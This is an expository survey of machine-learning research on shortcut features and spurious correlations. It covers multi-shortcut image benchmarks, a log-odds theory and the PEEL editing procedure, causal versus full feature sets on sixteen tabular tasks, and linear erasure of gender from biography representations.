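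As a remedy, Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of edit, along with a classifier that predicts which kind of change an image shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this method reached 96.7% accuracy in-distribution and 90.8% when both clues were wrong. It requires knowing every shortcut in advance. Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to future work, and two years later *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, still described the interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

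### Adding up the log-odds

Alavi's theory treats each feature as evidence for or against a label. Suppose that a bird's shape agrees with the label in 85% of training images, the background in 90% and a watermark in 80%. The three features err independently given the label, and the two labels are equally common. By Bayes' rule, a feature that agrees with the label a fraction p of the time multiplies the odds of the label it points to by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each feature contributes its log-odds:

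log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives 1.73 for the shape, 2.20 for the background and 1.39 for the watermark. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these contributions.

An edit covers a shortcut if it randomises it without changing the label. The shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, and its log-odds are zero. The other contributions stay the same because the features are independent given the label. For an image whose core feature is right, the model's prediction is correct when this margin is above zero:

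margin = core log-odds + log-odds of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − log-odds of uncovered shortcuts that disagree

The table gives the margin for each group in the example.

| Misleading features | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Background | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Watermark | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
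| Both | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 | 1.73 |

With nothing covered, the model correctly classifies birds on the wrong background, because the shape and the watermark together outweigh the background (1.73 + 1.39 − 2.20 = 0.92). Covering the watermark lowers the total to −0.47, so the model misclassifies these birds. With only the background covered, the model classifies every group correctly, though it still uses the watermark.

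The worst group is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label. Its margin is the core's log-odds minus the log-odds of all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut removes a subtracted term, so the margin rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall. Accuracy may not improve, though. Covering the watermark raises the lowest margin from −1.85 to −0.46, but the model still answers wrongly because the margin is negative. In every other group, at least one uncovered shortcut supports the right label. Covering that shortcut reduces the group's margin by the shortcut's log-odds, and the model fails on the group if the margin was no larger than those log-odds.

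A researcher therefore does not have to cover every shortcut. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's log-odds exceed the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' log-odds, and covering the strongest shortcuts first is the quickest way to reach that point.

The example also shows how the noisy-core explanation applies to several shortcuts, since covering them lowers ordinary accuracy. With nothing covered, the model predicts the class that at least two of the three features indicate, and it is right on 94.1% of images from the original source. Covering the watermark lowers this to 90%, because the model then follows the background whenever it conflicts with the shape. Covering the background instead lowers it to 85%, the accuracy of the shape alone, and covering both also gives 85%.

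In this theory, the model fails on the group because it has lost a shortcut that happened to predict the correct label there. It does not rely more heavily on the remaining shortcuts, whereas in the regression example with two spurious features, removing one raised the weight on the other. A wider gap on UrbanCars therefore does not prove that a network has come to depend more on the remaining shortcut, although Li and colleagues describe it that way.

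Alavi proved the same rule for max-margin classifiers trained on data where the core feature and all uncovered shortcuts predict the label perfectly. In this version, the rule uses each feature's squared size instead of its log-odds.

The rule also assumes that every training image is edited. If only half are, a shortcut that agreed with the label 80% of the time still agrees 65% of the time, which leaves log-odds of 0.62. In the example, covering the watermark in half the images would keep the margin for birds on the wrong background just above zero, at 0.16, but the model would still use the watermark. In simulations with three shortcuts, when every example was edited, 98.4% of the predicted failures occurred, compared with 35% when half were edited.

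### Birds with watermarks

To test the theory on photographs, Alavi rebuilt Waterbirds with an additional shortcut, a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark. The background matched the bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched the bird in 90%. Because each image is made of separate layers, the background or watermark can be swapped without changing the bird, so every test bird can appear in all four groups. The network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the results are averages of five runs.

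| Covered | Neither wrong | Wrong background | Wrong watermark | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong watermark by 3.8 points, and covering the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong background by 5.7 points. Worst-group accuracy rose at every step. When both were covered, in-distribution accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 98.5%, because the bird itself reliably predicts the label.

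Covering the watermark during training did not increase the network's reliance on the background relative to the bird, which fits the idea of lost support. Swapping the background changed the network's output by 5.0 units on average, up from 4.4, while swapping the bird changed it by 11.2 units, up from 9.3.

The theory predicted the direction of the changes but not their size. Each of the four ways of covering one more shortcut affects four groups, giving 16 changes in accuracy. Twelve were at least one point in a consistent direction, all as the theory predicted. However, when the rule uses the network's average reliance on each feature, every group has a positive margin from the start, so no group should fail. The errors came from the birds that were hardest to recognise, which the average does not show.

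Alavi repeated the experiment with six pretrained networks. Worst-group accuracy after standard training ranged from 54.7% for the smallest to 85.4% for a large CLIP model, so larger models with more pretraining relied less on the shortcuts but still used them. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to between 97.1% and 99.4% for all six networks.

### Cats and dogs with four shortcuts

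Removal lowered in-distribution accuracy much more in an experiment with a weaker core feature. The task was to tell cats from dogs in small CIFAR-10 photographs, with 4,000 training images of each. Alavi added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet18 trained from scratch scored 99.2% in-distribution and 0.0% on the worst group. With all four shortcuts covered, it scored 73.0% in-distribution and 70.9% on the worst group.

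The rule explains why worst-group accuracy stayed low until the last shortcut was covered. The network could learn to recognise the animals with about 73% accuracy, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.0. Each shortcut has log-odds of 2.9, so even one left uncovered outweighs the animal. Covering three of the four shortcuts gave an average worst-group accuracy of only 6.3%. The highest was 22.1%, reached by covering all but the tint, the shortcut the network relied on least.

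In-distribution accuracy fell by 26 points because the network learned the core features poorly. The photographs show the whole animal, so the limit is what a small network can learn from 8,000 tiny images. A better network or more data should make the loss smaller. Editing only half of the images gave an intermediate result, with accuracy of 85.7% in-distribution and 40.3% on the worst group.

Methods that use group labels did poorly. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, and giving more weight to the worst-performing group reached 34.4%. All four shortcuts conflict with the label at once in about one image in 160,000, so the training set probably contains no examples of the hardest group for these methods to reweight. Editing images can create such examples.

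With four shortcuts, there are 512 combinations of a set of already covered shortcuts, a newly covered shortcut and a group. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups that lost a helpful shortcut while another shortcut still pushed the network toward wrong answers.

In groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, covering another shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. This contradicts the prediction that accuracy would stay the same because the core feature, the animal, and the remaining shortcuts all agree with the label. The prediction assumes that the network reads the core feature correctly, but the network often misread the animal, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting those mistakes.

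Covering some shortcuts gave no protection against others. In a version with eight shortcuts, Alavi covered four and tested images in which only the uncovered ones were misleading. Accuracy on those images fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Among the 15 groups of this kind, accuracy fell significantly in 11 and improved in none.

The same experiment showed a weakness in a common test for shortcuts, which is to change a feature and check whether the predicted label changes. With eight shortcuts, the other seven usually outweighed the changed one, so at most 1.3% of predictions changed. The test found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring how much the network's output changed, even when the predicted label stayed the same, found all eight in every run.

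### Edits that change the label by mistake

The edits so far were exact. In practice, an image generator or a language model may produce them, and another program, a validator, decides which to accept. Suppose that an edit meant to replace only the background also turns a water bird into a land bird, and the validator accepts it with the label "water bird". This error teaches the model that the bird's shape is unreliable, while any shortcut that the edits don't change still agrees with the label.

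If a fraction δ of the training edits are false accepts, the core's agreement with the label falls from p to

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

All groups stay correct as long as the core's log-odds still exceed those of the uncovered shortcuts combined. Let q be the probability whose log-odds equal that combined total. The error rate then has to stay below

δ* = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

In the example, covering the background leaves only the watermark as a shortcut, so q is 0.80 and δ*, the limit on bad edits, is (0.85 − 0.80) / 0.70, or about 7%. Covering both shortcuts lowers q to 0.5 and raises the limit to 50%.

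In the most extreme case, a single false accept can make a max-margin classifier ignore the core altogether. This can happen when every uncovered shortcut agrees perfectly with the label in the training data. Suppose the background is covered and the watermark is not. A land bird mislabelled "water bird", with the watermark typical of water birds, has the same visible features as a correctly labelled land bird with the wrong watermark. The classifier has to misclassify that group to fit the false accept. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one false accept brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented this.

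With partial coverage, accuracy was also sensitive to false accepts on the bird photographs. With only the background covered, a 5% false-accept rate lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of standard training. When Alavi pasted in a bird of the other kind and left the surroundings unchanged, the network's prediction matched the new bird in 18% of images instead of 90%. With both shortcuts covered, the same error rate lowered worst-group accuracy only from 98.2% to 96.8%.

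Alavi had calculated limits in advance of 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but these were too optimistic. With both covered, the network labelled every image "land bird" once the error rate reached 20%. The calculation had assumed that the two kinds of bird were equally common, but only 21% were water birds. A model trained on this imbalance starts with a bias towards land birds, which the remaining evidence has to overcome. A corrected formula gives limits of 3% and 21%, which match the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as errors increased, without the sharp threshold that the theory predicts.

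A common training penalty made the errors worse. It requires the network to give similar predictions for an image and its edited copy, which is harmful when the copy shows a different bird. With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

### Finding and editing shortcuts automatically

Alavi combined these ideas in a procedure called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn:

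1. Propose several kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to images that the network has not trained on, and discard those the validator rejects.
3. Keep the kinds of edit that move the network's output more than harmless changes such as mirroring the image. Check 50 accepted edits of each kind, and drop the kind if too many have changed the label.
4. Retrain the network on edited images, then repeat until no new kind of edit passes.

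With exact edits, PEEL found both shortcuts in the bird photographs in every run and matched the network trained with known shortcuts. Without the check in step 3, the training data included edits that swapped the bird, and worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. The check used the true content of the images, which was known only because a program had assembled them.

A more automatic version identifies suspected shortcuts itself, so it doesn't need a list of them. It compares the images that are hardest for the network with those the network classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "a sea background". Either a library of exact operations or an image generator then makes the edits. The table shows worst-group accuracy for both kinds of edit, alongside the best of the methods that use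 group labels. The two Spawrious tasks involve telling dog breeds apart when the backgrounds change between training and testing.

| Dataset | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
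| CelebA, hair colour | 44.8% | 42.8% | not available | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one background per breed | 55.1% | 73.2% | not available | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per breed | 34.1% | 46.5% | not available | 44.1% |

On UrbanCars, exact edits removed both shortcuts with almost no side effects. In-distribution accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.0%, and accuracy when only the background or only the object was wrong was within two points of that. But the procedure only had to choose the right edits from a library of the operations used to build these datasets, and no such library exists for ordinary photographs.

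Training on generated edits worked better than standard training on five of the six tasks, but scored 13 to 22 points lower than training on exact edits wherever Alavi could compare the two, mainly because the generator often left the shortcut in place. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, and none of the three editing methods in a pilot test reliably added or removed a watermark. The validator, a vision-language model, often accepted edits that had failed.

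Damage to the object was a problem only when the generator could redraw the whole picture. One popular image editor altered the bird or car in at least 75% of its edits, and the validator still accepted many of them. Restricting changes to the area outside the object cut this damage to under 0.3% of edited training images. This restriction works for backgrounds but not for features of the object itself. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, two of three runs kept no edits. The third kept beards and a sports stadium as the features to edit, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%.

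Automatic discovery did not help with text either. Alavi trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. The search for shortcuts found mostly stylistic features, such as sentence length, and never identified overlap. Accuracy on HANS was 59.0% with standard training, 62.8% with the selected edits, and 64.7% with all 12 available kinds of rewriting. A method given the overlap shortcut in advance reached 69.8%.

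## Sixteen tabular tasks: causal features against all features

Most of the interventions described so far require someone to find the shortcuts first. A rule from the study of causation would avoid this search by training the model only on features that cause the outcome. In theory, a cause should have the same effect in a new place, while a feature that is only correlated with the outcome may not stay correlated there. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this rule on 16 prediction tasks from health, education, employment, social benefits and politics. They found no task on which it clearly improved accuracy in a new population.

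The data were tables in which each row held, for example, one person's survey answers. Features were removed by deleting their columns, which left the other columns intact. This avoided the damage to other features that complicates experiments with edited images.

### Sorting the columns

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is very unlikely to affect it. Because this strict rule may miss real causes, they also defined a broader set of "arguably causal" features, which adds those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Anti-causal features are those the outcome affects, as a disease affects its symptoms.

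One task was to predict whether a person had a diabetes diagnosis, using 25 features from a US health survey.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, ever having smoked 100 cigarettes |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Weight, diet, drinking, exercise, income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, past stroke, health insurance |
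| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Weight is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

Each task used one population for training and in-distribution testing, and another for out-of-distribution testing. The diabetes models were trained on White respondents and tested out of distribution on respondents of other races. The income models were trained on other regions and tested on New England. The high blood pressure models were trained on people of normal weight or below and tested on people who were overweight or obese.

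The researchers applied up to 23 learning methods to each task, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shifts. They tried 50 settings of each method on each of the three main feature sets (causal, arguably causal and all), training about 42,000 models in total. For each method they kept the model with the highest in-distribution validation accuracy, so the choice did not depend on the unseen population.

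### All features won or tied every time

On all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy, or tied for it within error bars, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Removing features therefore never clearly helped, but it did not always hurt. On seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

Features could improve accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On diabetes, Nastl and Hardt found that always predicting "no diabetes" came within about one percentage point of the best out-of-distribution accuracy. On income, the gap was more than ten points.

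On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new population with all features than with causal features. Causal features did better on this measure only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the majority label. The fall in accuracy is, however, a poor measure of reliance on unstable features. A model that gives everyone the same label uses no features, yet it loses 4.7 points on diabetes and 21.6 points on a poverty task because the labels are more evenly balanced in the new population.

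Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better in-distribution than always guessing the most common label, and on two of the tasks they did extremely badly out-of-distribution. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features still improved out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks, so a feature's performance alone is a poor guide to how useful it is alongside other features.

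Methods that automatically look for invariant relationships did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training populations to run them, none of these methods, including Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation, improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already found that carefully tuned standard training matched specialised methods on image datasets. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually returned none. In a preliminary run, the only cause of unemployment that one of them returned was being born in South Dakota.

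### The exception was a cause

Some features could be in the wrong group, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing single features from the causal set or adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks, leaving out two intensive-care tasks with 7,491 features each. Testing 500 subsets is a weaker check than it may seem, because the income task's 23 features alone allow about 8 million subsets, and a random subset usually discards useful features along with any harmful ones.

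ASSISTments was the only task in which some subsets of the features outperformed the full set. The model predicts whether a student using an online learning tool will answer a question correctly on the first attempt. The training data came from about 700 schools and the test data from ten others. Every subset that outperformed the full set lacked the column for the skill the question tests, such as rounding.

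The one feature worth dropping was the skill column, which is a cause because the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right. The mix of skills differed considerably between the training and test schools, but Nastl and Hardt could not explain why the column did harm. The column may count as spurious if the word means unstable, but not if it means non-causal.

A further test removed non-causal features one at a time. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell significantly when marital status was removed from the income task, state of residence from the blood-pressure task, and the hospital from a sepsis task. These features probably stand in for social and economic conditions that the tables do not record directly, which is close to the noisy-core explanation.

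### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for causal features concerns the worst case. Suppose that the table includes every direct cause of the outcome, and that these causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere. Suppose also that a new population may have any feature set to any value, however extreme. A model f that follows the true causal relationship then minimises

max over interventions Q of E_Q[ℓ(y, f(x))]

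where E_Q is the average over the population that intervention Q produces, and ℓ is the loss. This does not imply that the causal model is the most accurate in any particular population.

For example, let x be a risk factor, y = x + e the severity of a disease, and r = y + n a symptom, where x, e and n are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited data, the causal model predicts y as x, and the full model predicts it as (x + r)/2. In a new population, either the symptom reading or the disease severity is higher by δ for everyone, for a reason not recorded in the data. The table below gives each model's mean squared error.

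| Shift δ | Symptom shifts: full | Symptom shifts: causal | Disease shifts: full | Disease shifts: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 10 |

When only the symptom shifts, the causal model is better once δ exceeds about 1.4, roughly 0.8 of the symptom's standard deviation. The full model's error grows without limit as δ increases, so the causal model is better in the worst case. When the disease shifts, the full model is always better because the symptom reflects a change that the risk factor does not. The theorem rules out this second case by assuming that the causes always produce the outcome in the same way.

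Nastl and Hardt's simulations are consistent with this. They shifted the outcome, the features or hidden common causes by varying amounts, and models trained on all features were the most accurate except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features. They do not dispute the theorem but doubt that ordinary tabular data meet its assumptions.

### When the reweighting argument holds

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using every feature works so well. If all populations contain the same kinds of example in different proportions (that is, they are positive reweightings of one another), the classifier with the fewest errors in one population also has the fewest in the others.

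This claim is too broad as stated. It holds if the weights depend only on the features, because the probability of each label given the features then stays the same. It can fail if the weights also depend on the label. In the earlier example with bird shapes and backgrounds, the background's agreement with the label fell from 90% to 10%. That change is a positive reweighting in which images with a matching background count one ninth as much as before and the others count nine times as much. Yet the best classifier switches from following the background to predicting the opposite label.

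In general, if an example with features x and label y gets weight w(x, y), reweighting multiplies the odds of label 1 by

w(x, 1) / w(x, 0)

The best prediction for x changes only if this moves the odds past 1. A label with a probability of 90% has odds of 9, so the ratio would have to fall below 1/9 to reverse the prediction. Moderate shifts therefore change only uncertain predictions.

Extra features can make the favourable case more likely. If two populations differ only in age structure, the weights depend on the features alone as long as age is one of them. Without age, the relationship between the remaining features and the outcome may differ between the populations. Even in the favourable case, the argument concerns the best possible classifier, and a real model may be far from it for kinds of people who were rare in training.

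### Non-causal does not mean unstable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the experiment had not tested stable features against unstable ones. They looked at three of the tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. Many of the features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth for income, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between populations. For many non-causal features, that relationship barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels or unrecorded common causes.

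Another possible reason is that the theory predicts a stable relationship only between the outcome and all of its causes together, so the relationship with any single cause can change when the other causes are distributed differently.

In a simulation, the causal model outperformed the full model when the sign of the non-causal features' association with the outcome was reversed at test time. Without the reversal, the full model did better. This confirms that the stability of the association matters, but it does not show how often real associations reverse.

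The causal sets were also small, with 5 of the 7,491 features in each intensive-care task and 4 of 25 for diabetes. They probably omitted many real causes, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are included. This is less of a problem for the broader sets, but some of those contained almost every feature. For sepsis, the arguably causal set had 39 of 40 features, so that comparison tests the removal of only one feature.

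Some clinical data do contain associations that would be dangerous to rely on. In the 1990s, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 US hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of death and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk than others because, as Caruana and colleagues later pointed out, hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved lives. Using this association to send asthmatic patients home would deny them the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

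Testing the model at another hospital with the same policy would not expose the problem. Deleting the asthma column would not solve it either, because the model would then treat asthma as irrelevant to the risk. The data don't include how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care.

In another case, a hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, and models trained on raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models remained fairly robust if experts had first merged different measurements of the same bodily quantity, which kept the information in the unstable columns.

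### Later tests of stable and causal features

Newer methods apply causal ideas less strictly. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) chooses features that give a low average error and similar errors across populations, and reports better out-of-distribution predictions than competing selection methods on real tabular data. Because it selects for stability directly, it can keep a feature that is an effect of the target rather than a cause, as long as that feature is stable.

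*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features. On US census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its in-distribution performance when the state or the year changed. In two of the three shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than the raw features. This is evidence against building features from correlations alone, but it doesn't show that models should use only causal features. A weak model can also retain a high share of its performance, for example if it always predicts the same label.

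*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant models often perform worse than models trained the standard way. The training data may not reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict the outcome poorly. The paper's example is skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom changes between the populations, while another may not. A model restricted to causes ignores both symptoms, even though the second could be informative and safe to use.

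A few labelled examples from the new population can settle which set of features to use. Kostin and colleagues proved for linear regression that the gap in error between the candidate models has to be at least of the order of

log(number of candidates) / number of labelled examples

If the gap is smaller, no method can reliably pick the better model and gain from it. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very different.

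The advice to train the best in-distribution model also may not hold as well for very large datasets. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on up to about ten million rows. More data usually improved results both in and out of distribution. But when they selected neural networks by in-distribution validation, as Nastl and Hardt had done, more data improved in-distribution results and worsened out-of-distribution results on several tasks, starting at around a million rows. Selecting the networks on validation data closer to the test population generally prevented this, with no features removed.

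### Adapting unstable features instead of dropping them

An unstable feature may still be informative in a new population if the model learns its new meaning. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, showed how to do this without any new labels. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first uses several training populations to learn a predictor from stable features and to separate out the unstable ones. In the new population it then works as follows:

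1. Use the stable predictor to give each unlabelled example a pseudo-label.
2. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct its probabilities for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Add the two classifiers' log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which both of them include.

Let a₀ and a₁ be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the two classes, and let q be the probability of pseudo-label 1 given the unstable features. The corrected probability of the true label 1 is

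(q + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

Suppose that 10% of red digits truly have label 1 and that pseudo-labels are right 75% of the time in both classes. Then 30% of red digits get pseudo-label 1 (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25), and the correction recovers the true 10%, since (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.10. The method can estimate a₀ and a₁ without labels if the stable predictor's probabilities are accurate.

The proof requires the stable features to keep their relationship with the label and to be at least slightly informative about it. It also requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label. Otherwise, the errors in the pseudo-labels would depend on the unstable features and the correction would be wrong.

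On the coloured digits with reversed colours, standard training scored 27.9% and a network trained on greyscale images scored 72.1%. Stable Feature Boosting scored 70.6% before adapting to the new colours and 88.1% afterwards, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. Removing colour prevented the failure but left accuracy about 18 points below what a model could reach by using colour correctly. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, improvements over standard training were smaller, at about 1 to 6 points. On a medical image dataset, all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

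The hardest requirement to meet is a good stable predictor. If the predictor always gives the same label, a₀ + a₁ equals 1 and the correction divides by zero. If it is only slightly better than a constant prediction, the method needs a lot of unlabelled data. Causal features alone would be a poor basis for this predictor on the seven tasks where Nastl and Hardt's causal models mostly predicted the majority label.

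## Erasing a feature inside the model: occupations and gender

A researcher can remove a feature from a table by deleting its column, but gender appears throughout a written biography, in names, pronouns, words such as "husband", and what people choose to mention. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset that has become a common test for removing such features. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from everything after the opening sentence, which states it.

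Gender is the spurious feature because most of these occupations are dominated by one gender. Only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set were women. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified.

### Deleting names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues began by deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from every biography and retraining the classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, and the gap between men and women narrowed but did not close.

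New classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining text, and were correct 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. An occupation classifier trained without names and pronouns also put more weight on the word "women" than one trained on the full text. Similarly, in Khani and Liang's regression example, removing one spurious feature increased the weight on another. So many words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues considered deleting them all unfeasible.

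### Projecting gender out

Linear erasure instead edits the list of numbers into which a model converts a text. We can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier for gender picks out a direction w in that space and scores each biography by how far it lies along w. Subtracting that part of the biography's position makes the classifier useless:

x′ = x − (w·x)w

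Here x is the original list, x′ is the edited one, and w has length 1. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) from this step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender.
2. Subtract its direction from every biography's list of numbers.
3. Train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until gender is no longer predictable.
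4. Retrain the final layer of the occupation classifier on the edited lists.

The table shows results for three ways of representing a biography. The gender gap is the difference between the shares of men and women correctly classified in each occupation, combined across occupations as a root mean square.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
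| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word vectors (FastText) | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for BERT but lowered accuracy by almost six points. It took 300 rounds, each removing a direction that could hold other information. Fewer rounds may be enough, since in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also disturbed the similarities between words less.

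Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one direction can be enough. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if men and women have the same average representation, and some linear classifier can if the averages differ. An eraser therefore only has to remove the difference between the two averages. LEACE does so while changing the representations as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction that separates the averages, and reverses the rescaling:

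r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W does the rescaling and W⁺ reverses it, P picks out the gender direction in the rescaled space, and μ is the overall average.

On BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. INLP lost more accuracy for a similar reduction in the gap. But when the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the LEACE-edited representations, accuracy recovered only to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

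In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between directions. Both methods hide the same information from linear classifiers, so the older method's extra loss probably came from damage to other features. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

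These guarantees cover only linear classifiers. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

### When the two directions overlap

Even erasing a single direction can remove part of the core feature. Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, the second is +1 for men and −1 for women, and both have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two features are at right angles, so it seems possible to erase gender without affecting occupation.

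Now suppose that there are as many men as women, and that 80% of the men are surgeons and 80% of the women are nurses. The average man is at (0.6, 1) and the average woman at (−0.6, −1). The line between them leans towards the occupation axis, and erasure removes everything along that line. One number survives:

first number − 0.6 × second number

| Group | Occupation signal before | Surviving signal | Correct after erasure |
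|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 1 | 0.4 | 75.4% |
| Female surgeons | 1 | 1.6 | 99.7% |
| Male nurses | −1 | −1.6 | 99.7% |
| Female nurses | −1 | −0.4 | 75.4% |

Before erasure, the first number alone can classify 97.7% of every group correctly. Afterwards, the best possible accuracy is 80.2% with the original mix of people and 87.5% if all four groups are equally common. So accuracy falls even on balanced data, where the gender shortcut doesn't help. In the surviving number, being a man lowers the score for surgeon, because men and women could not otherwise have the same average score when four times as many men are surgeons.

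He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict arises whenever the two labels are correlated. The argument is short. Suppose that a score reveals nothing about gender within an occupation, so that it averages m₁ for all surgeons and m₀ for all nurses. The average for men minus the average for women is then

(share of men who are surgeons − share of women who are surgeons) × (m₁ − m₀)

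In the example this is 0.6 × (m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if m₁ equals m₀, and then the score can't distinguish the occupations. An eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore either destroy the linear signal for occupation or leave gender detectable within each occupation, as in the example, where female surgeons average 1.6 and male surgeons 0.4. This remaining difference could be why the gender gap returned when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier, since the gap compares men and women in the same occupation.

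He and colleagues address this by removing only the differences between genders within each occupation. In the example, that deletes the second number and leaves the first intact. They tried it on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the feature to erase was a chest tube. It recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE, and chest tubes stayed about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The method needs labels for both the task and the unwanted feature.

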